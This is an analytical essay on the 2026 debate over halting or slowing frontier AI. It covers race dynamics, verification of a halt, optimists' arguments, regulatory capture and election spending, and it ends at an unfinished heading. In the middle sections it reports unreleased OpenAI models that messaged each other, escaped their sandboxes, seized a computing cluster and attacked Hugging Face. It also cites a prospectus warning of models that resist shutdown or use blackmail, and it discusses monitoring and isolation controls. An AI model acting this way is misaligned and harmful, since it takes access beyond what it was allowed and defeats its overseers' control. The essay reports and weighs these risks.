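Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hutchinson that he agreed with Gates about the problem but not with some of his remedies. He accepts a tax on robots that replace workers. He says a token tax is like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter, because it measures effort and not the number of workers displaced, and that it could also drive Americans to Chinese models. A government could reduce the shift to Chinese models by taxing tokens where customers use them, wherever the model comes from, but the tax would still not measure how many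 workers were displaced.

Etzioni also thinks the United States should give its existing agencies better policies instead of creating new ones. This would be quicker, and Gates says there is no time to move slowly. But Gates argues that separate agencies will each miss part of the problem, since a labour ministry may understand jobs but not security risks. Both could be right if governments used existing agencies for urgent rules on biology while they built something wider.

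### Why competing firms do not stop alone

Russell appealed to governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying they were failing in their duty by letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that he believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that investors would fire any who did so alone.

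Russell also compared AI with nuclear power, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). European reactors must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Russell said some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and engineers had told him 60 or 70%, so the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures he cited give a factor of about 1 million to 7 million. He also compared a yearly limit for reactors with guesses about AI that cover no stated period. Even a gap a thousand times smaller would be unacceptable in a reactor, but Russell treated those guesses as if they were measured failure rates.

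A simple game shows why firms might race even though they would all prefer to stop. Suppose two firms share a market worth 12 points. If both stop or both race, each gets half the market. If only one races, it gets the whole market. Each firm that races also creates danger that lowers each firm's result by 3 points. The numbers are invented, and the first in each cell is Firm A's result.

| | Firm B stops | Firm B races |
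|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stops** | 6, 6 | −3, 9 |
| **Firm A races** | 9, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B stops, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by stopping. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −3 by stopping. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 0, although each would get 6 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, let b be the business a firm gains by racing and d the harm that its own racing does to it. In this example, b is 6 and d is 3. A firm races whenever b is greater than d, even though each firm loses 2d when both race. If d were greater than b, as it would be for a founder who thought his own lab was likely to kill him, the firm would stop without any agreement. The dilemma therefore best describes leaders who think the total danger is large but their own contribution to it is small.

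A government can change the result by penalizing firms that race. In the table, a firm always gets 3 points more by racing than by stopping, so a penalty of more than 3 points would make both firms stop if every violator were caught. If inspectors caught only half the violators, the penalty would have to be more than 6 points.

Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes a conversation with Russell and calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. Gilman reports that Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. Gates has heard much the same from others in the industry. But in a prisoner's dilemma a firm races even when its rival stops, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for a leader who makes this offer sincerely.

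Suppose the first firm to race creates most of the danger, which takes 8 points from each firm, and a second racer takes away only 1 more. If B stops, A now gets 6 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets −8 by stopping and −3 by racing. Each firm does better by matching the other, so an agreement that both trusted would hold without penalties.

It is hard to know which game the labs are playing. Amodei has since come out against a pause, and a chief executive's investors may value market share more than he does. A government that cannot tell which game it is should include penalties in any agreement. Firms can also slow down without stopping. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in November. But a firm gives up much less in a short delay than in a full stop, so the delay is weak evidence about whether a firm would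 stop while others continued.

One chief executive, whom Russell would not name, told him that governments would step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case. Russell says Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars.

### Whether anyone could verify a halt

Firms and countries will not keep to a halt for long if they suspect that others are cheating. Inspectors would have a big advantage because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and satellites can photograph the datacentres that hold them. With help from whistle-blowers, inspectors could track the chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and check records of what they run.

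But the same chips also run finished models. Under Tallinn's proposal people could keep using existing AI, so the datacentres would stay busy and inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, which would be far easier to hide.

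Supporters of a halt can reply that inspectors do not have to catch every violator if the penalty is large enough, and that regulators could lower the permitted amount of computing power as algorithms improve. Penalties work only if inspectors catch a violator before it builds superintelligence, since a penalty would mean little to a company or state that already had it. "Pacing the Frontier," which lab employees signed, said that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist. A short pause in the largest training runs would be much easier to check than a ban lasting decades.

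### China and the cost of waiting

Etzioni worries that China will overtake America if America slows down. The Future of Life Institute answered a similar objection to the 2023 letter by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. The first argument does not support Tallinn's moratorium, which has no fixed end. The second still applies, but it would restrain China only if China's leaders believed it.

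The objection is strongest against a halt by America alone. The payoff table applies to two countries as well as to two firms, so the rivalry is a reason to negotiate an international halt. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Negotiators would still need a way to check compliance inside China. Xi's dismissal of Amodei's much milder proposal is not encouraging.

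A halt would also delay the benefits of better AI. Gates expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce. In America, hospitals already use it to detect strokes on scans. Tallinn replies that existing models would remain available. They could provide much of what Gates describes, because many clinics and farms have yet to adopt them. But a halt would delay treatments that only more capable models could help discover, and some patients would die waiting for them.

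The 2025 statement would sacrifice less in the short run, since companies could keep developing systems well below superintelligence. But a ban that became permanent could be an existential catastrophe, because it would waste humanity's potential. The statement includes conditions for lifting the ban but does not specify who would decide when they had been met.

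## Leaders who think the danger is overstated

Some technology leaders reject a halt, and even a coordinated slowdown, because they think the danger is small. The most prominent are Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Yann LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the start-up AMI Labs; Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google Brain; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They all accept that AI can do some harm, but they don't expect it to end civilisation, and they think companies can mostly deal with the harm as they would with harm from any other product.

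### What they say now

Zuckerberg has disagreed with Musk in public since July 2017. Musk had just told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it did harm. When a viewer of a live Facebook broadcast asked about such fears, Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

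By 2026 Zuckerberg's objection had narrowed. He wrote on 15 September that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could slow down without waiting for the others. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he gave Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said. Later that month he told NBC News that he saw no need for "industrywide coordination", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). But he supports independent evaluators, as Mathur (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, so he accepts part of Amodei's plan.

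Huang sounds more certain. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that he called Altman and Amodei irresponsible for their "doomsday narratives". A few weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He also told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which leaves room for a company to stop. His 0% covers only the next few years, so someone could accept it and still worry about 2040. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm, but he also dismisses extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026).

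In March 2016, when Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He had already made this remark, his best known, in a 2015 interview that appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He admitted that such machines might be possible some day (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). His point was that it was too early to worry about them, just as nobody needs to plan for crowds on Mars before the first person has landed. Stuart Russell replied that the AI industry was more like a project to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe. Russell's comparison now seems the better one, because several companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

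Ng still rejects the fear of extinction. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing extinction was about one in 10 million over a century, and in September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the fear was "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). But by October he was using a different comparison, telling an audience in New Delhi that engineers had made aeroplanes safe by finding and fixing one problem after another, and that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI" (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). This comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that it is too early to work on making AI safe.

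Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has moved closer to the views of those giving the warnings. In 2023, while running the start-up Inflection AI, he called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical issues such as privacy and bias (Confino, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, 2023). Even then he wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, perhaps with licences like those for handling anthrax. He now heads Microsoft AI, and in January 2026 he wrote that developers must be able to contain a system before they try to align it, because "you can't steer something you can't control" (NDTV Profit, *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control*, 2026). Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* reports that in September he said the latest warnings were neither over-alarmist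 nor self-interested.

### Intelligence does not bring a will to power

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people fear AI because they mistake the wish to dominate, a human trait, for a feature of intelligence. Humans evolved this wish because their ancestors lived in groups where status helped them survive and have children. Intelligence evolved too, but neither trait requires the other. LeCun often points to orangutans, which are clever, live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another. On this view, an AI, which has no such ancestors, would want power only if somebody gave it that wish.

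Andreessen made the same case more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and said it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that people who predict an AI takeover never say what evidence would prove them wrong.

Neither man's argument rebuts the case for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on AI wishing to dominate. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't if somebody switches it off. Hinton made a similar point in September 2026, when he warned that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people.

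LeCun answers that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives, so that it considers only plans that respect them. This would be a good answer if engineers could write those limits correctly. But he is describing a design he would like to see, whereas developers of current language models try to train them to behave well and then test whether the training worked.

The attack on Hugging Face was a real test of this disagreement. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged details of flaws they had found in common software, used these flaws to escape their sandboxes (the closed environments they ran in), and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. From there they reached the internet and attacked several organisations,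 including Hugging Face.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He may well be right that the agents had no wish for power. But nobody had asked them to seize a cluster, and they took computing power and access as a means to another goal, as the argument about subgoals predicts. The incident therefore fits LeCun's view of machines' goals but is evidence against his conclusion that people can relax.

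It is still far from a takeover. OpenAI regained control, and Amodei's finding that models are psychologically messy is some reason to doubt that they will all pursue power single-mindedly.

### Danger will appear gradually, and people will fix it

Huang compares AI with cars, Ng with aeroplanes and LeCun with jets. All three expect engineers to learn from small failures before they face large ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades.

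They start by distinguishing between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to reorganise their work around it. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can kill tend to adopt new methods even more slowly. So even if a lab made a sudden discovery, its effects would spread through the economy gradually.

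Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a system without perfectly aligning it. An operator can give it few permissions, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and install a mechanism that cuts it off when something goes wrong. Companies would want to see a system succeed at minor tasks before they trusted it with critical ones. A takeover would therefore require many people to drop ordinary precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People have power largely because of their tools, and could use AI as a tool against a dangerous AI.

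Much of this is persuasive, but it applies best to AI that somebody has chosen to adopt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models, and no customer had given them access. Slow adoption offers little protection from a system that takes access for itself inside the lab. Recursive self-improvement would also happen there. Fist and Khan worry that every week, or even every day, it could bring a jump in ability like that of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. They admit that a shortage of computing power or data could prevent this, and that one independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration as of August.

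LeCun expects human-level AI to take longer because he thinks large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the wrong route to it. In his view, they learn mainly from text and understand little about the physical world. At least one forecast he made on this basis was wrong. In a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about two years.

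In May 2026 he was still calling AI tools powerful but not very good at reasoning, according to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*. In Seoul on 12 October he said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are big exceptions. AI systems would need to write software to improve themselves, and hacking depends on it too.

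LeCun may still be right that robots need a new kind of AI, but he is trying to build it. In Seoul, he called for systems that can understand their surroundings and predict what to do next. A stall in language models would give people more time, but it would not make the systems that replaced those models safe.

A more basic objection is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people and still leave investigators with wreckage to study. Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone, but after extinction nobody would be left to regulate. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks people will learn the answers that matter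 most too late. Both his estimate and Huang's estimate of zero are personal judgements. The problem of learning too late would remain even if the true figure were much lower than Irving's.

The comparison with aviation also supports more public control than Huang wants, because aeroplanes became safe through both engineering and law. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Huang called safety an engineering issue rather than a legal one, and that Zuckerberg agreed. Suleyman used aviation in 2023 to argue for regulation, saying that passengers would never have trusted airlines without safety protocols.

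Zuckerberg relies instead on customers and the threat of lawsuits. These give companies a reason to fix ordinary faults, but a company can't be fined or lose customers after a catastrophe it doesn't survive. Meta's own history is not reassuring either. In August it agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims from dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. If those claims were sound, the threat of lawsuits came too late to protect many of its users.

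The events of 2026 partly supported the optimists. People noticed the attack, nobody died, and companies began to improve their defences. In September Nvidia released a platform that keeps agents in isolated environments and monitors them from separate processors, which can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. An Nvidia executive said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if labs had used it early enough. The company was promoting its own product, but isolation and monitoring are the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. LeCun's charge that the sandboxes were badly designed also supports the case for such controls. But a leading lab had failed to contain its own agents, which is less reassuring.

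### Delay costs lives and growth

Zuckerberg said in 2017 that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. In his earlier essay, he had promised a tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, and faster economic growth with higher wages. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI while America held back.

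These leaders are right that delaying AI would harm people, even though nobody can name them. A patient who dies a year before a cure arrives has lost as much as someone who dies in an accident. The February 2026 newsletter essay *AI's superintelligence gamble* frames the whole debate as a question of whether pausing is riskier than going ahead.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. If a year's delay led to a million deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 to save more lives than it took, since about 8 billion people are alive. Ng puts the risk at one in 10 million. Removing that risk entirely would save 800 lives on average, far fewer than the delay would take. But if the delay lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million. The million deaths are an invented figure and the calculation ignores future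 generations, but even so, the harm from delay settles little until people agree roughly how large the risk is. Bostrom has made a more detailed comparison of this kind.

Governments could also slow only some research. Fist and Khan suggest moving researchers and computers away from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and toward applications, defence and safety. Suleyman wants specialised systems for fields such as medicine, an approach he calls "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft says one such system correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for human doctors.

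That result supports Suleyman's case less than it appears to. The doctors worked without the colleagues and reference books they would normally use, which makes the gap larger than it would be in a hospital. The system also got its best score by directing a general-purpose OpenAI model, so the medical benefit depended on the progress in general-purpose AI that a slowdown would delay.

AI became more useful in 2026, so delaying it would mean giving up more benefits. It also became more dangerous. Fist and Khan cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes, and some of the skills that could help a scientist find a treatment could also help someone make a weapon. Zuckerberg said that delaying Muse by several months was clearly the right thing for people, so he accepts that safety can justify some delay. He disagrees with Amodei about how much delay is justified and who should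 decide.

### Central control is the greater threat

TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He expects people to get most of their information through AI, so whoever controlled it could shape what they believe. In an August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg likewise argued that the power of advanced AI should not belong to a handful of companies, institutions or governments. Andreessen wants developers to be free to publish open models without interference.

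A serious objection to strict controls is that they could concentrate power. A government could abuse the powers it would need to enforce a halt, and small developers might be unable to meet its rules. Rules meant to keep AI under human control could therefore make a permanent tyranny more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few organisations hold powerful models, a failure at one of them can do great damage. They would rather make society resilient by spreading defensive tools widely.

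But power can also concentrate when governments do nothing. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If self-improvement speeds up, the same delay could leave the public much further behind. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, complained in June that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research. He proposed instead that the leading lab promise not to use its best model for such research, while everyone else could (Willison, 2026).

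Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but the second-placed lab could use the leader's model to build a better one. His rule would reduce the leader's advantage without necessarily slowing the race. That would suit Howard, who wants self-improvement to be open to everyone.

The case for spreading AI widely is strong where defenders benefit as much as attackers do. In cybersecurity, a company can use a new model to find and repair holes in its software before criminals exploit them. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because nobody can patch billions of human bodies like software. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But anybody with enough skill can reverse that tuning in an open model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

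## Critics who see self-interest in the warnings

Other critics care less about the size of the danger than about who gains from talking about it. They charge that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerously powerful, that big companies ask for costly rules to keep out smaller rivals, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. People often treat these charges of marketing, regulatory capture and distraction as one, but they need different evidence. They also don't fit together easily, because a company that wants strict rules to hold back its rivals is not using its warnings to avoid regulation.

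### Danger as advertising

A warning could help sell AI in two ways. Investors may take it as a sign that the technology is powerful enough to be worth a great deal, and the company giving it can present itself as the careful supplier. The website The State of AI made the second point in September 2026, calling existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because discussing it had helped set the company's products apart from its competitors'.

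Amodei partly agrees that safety helps sell AI models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he thinks businesses want models they can easily control and understand. But a bank that wants a reliable chatbot has no obvious reason to pay more to a supplier that fears human extinction.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published on 26 October, is a better test because the company wrote it for people deciding whether to buy its shares, who can sue if it misleads them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of 277 pages for risks when it listed in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning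 humanity of existential risk*.

Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers like long lists because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company described in advance. But the mention of extinction is unusual. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that few if any companies had ever suggested that their product could lead to it.

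If fear of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic would have good reason to emphasize it in its S-1. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The founders' letter to investors comes closer to advertising. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes their line that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", though even there it is the technology's power that would attract a buyer.

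The listing gives Anthropic new reasons to say less about danger and to move faster. The company could raise as much as $100 billion. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less for that reason. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how this pressure might arise if OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot and analysts decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe.

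The founders will keep most control through a special class of share, so outside shareholders could not easily force a change of course. But Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Anyone who buys the shares on that basis has a financial reason to oppose the speed limits that Amodei wants governments to impose.

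### Rules that protect big companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the classic form of regulatory capture, in which established firms support strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might gain more from the loss of a competitor than it spent on compliance. Andreessen made this accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, comparing chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

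In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Critics can cite this as an example of self-interest, since a licensing requirement suits a company that is confident of getting a licence.

In Brussels, however, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The company asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting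 job descriptions.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's aims. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper affected the Act. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate appearance and might have changed its mind in between. But in May, the month of that appearance, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

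This record does not fit Stigler's model well. A company that wanted costly rules as a barrier would be unlikely to ask to be left out of the costliest category. OpenAI resisted rules for products it was already selling, while Altman invited rules for the most powerful systems, many of which did not exist yet. A company would profit from that combination even if it sincerely feared those later systems.

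Policy experts also worry more about weak rules than strict ones. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study by a fellow at the research organisation RAND and three Harvard researchers, defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, capture can produce weak rules or none at all. Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, academia and civil society, most of them in the United States. He did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

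Most of the interviewees feared that industry would secure weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Another said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

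In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. A company sets the agenda when, for example, it persuades officials that regulation would let China win, or when its voluntary safety policy becomes the model for a law. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have already captured American AI policy, and most of their interviewees did not think they had. The sample is small, and the counts don't measure how often these methods work.

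*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news stories from around four international AI events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of regulatory capture, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", meaning attempts to influence officials or regulations through the way companies frame the issue. One of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, cautioned that they could not draw a causal conclusion. Journalists also tend to report lobbying that already looks suspicious, so the count is a poor measure of how common regulatory capture is.

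### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, large AI companies' money went both to candidates who wanted strict AI rules and to candidates who opposed them. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. If strict rules served every large AI company, the money should all have gone to candidates who wanted them. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

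| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Backers include** | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

OpenAI president Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Andreessen and his business partner Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The group's high success rate is misleading because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

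The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives his totals as $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. These differ slightly from the groups' own totals.

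That victory cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that their largest expenditure in those races was more than $4.1 million to support the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

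Brockman's donation is awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive asks for regulation while its president pays to fight it. The donation supports the charge that the industry captures regulation by keeping the rules weak. It is also easier for an industry to block a law than to get one passed. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

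Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret. It may show that the company means what it says, but Anthropic might also want competitors to pay for precautions it already takes, a motive that one of Wei's interviewees attributed to large firms generally. The design of a rule gives some evidence of the motive for supporting it. A rule that applies only to the few largest developers burdens Anthropic and spares start-ups, while a costly licence for every developer would do more to protect Anthropic's position.

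### Attention taken from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR research institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem is what the industry believes. They make their case in a 2024 paper, which DAIR introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of some of these movements look forward to enhanced humans or settlements in space, while longtermism is the view that the long-run future is a main concern of ethics.

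Gebru and Torres trace the framework behind much of the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power "while using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

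In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It is broad enough to cover both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it. The history of an idea also cannot settle whether the idea is true. If Gebru and Torres are right about the industry's beliefs, the charge that the warnings are marketing becomes weaker, because leaders who act on an ideology are not simply making a sales pitch. Gebru and Torres's complaint about accountability does not depend on the history, though, because a company can talk about saving humanity while treating people unfairly through its current products.

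The journal *Nature* made a narrower complaint in a 2023 editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

The distraction charge holds only if talk of extinction causes something that in turn reduces attention to present harm. One suggestion is that it creates hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether hype would lead people to neglect current harms, even if the warnings did cause it, since more hype might just as easily attract more scrutiny.

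Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

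The headlines about catastrophic risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms, whereas the distraction charge implies that concern about those harms should have fallen. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

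One result did suggest that the warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce that result. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

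These are good experiments, but five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the participants were ordinary members of the public. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could still take time and money from other subjects even if voters worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, leaves this possibility open. OpenAI's record in 2022 and 2023 is one reason to take it seriously, since Altman's proposal for the most powerful systems drew attention in Washington while his company worked in Brussels to lighten the rules for its existing products.

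The 2026 elections suggest that voters, at least, were not distracted from immediate concerns about AI. After months of warnings about extinction, two-thirds of them told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict datacentres.

### Signs that the fear is real

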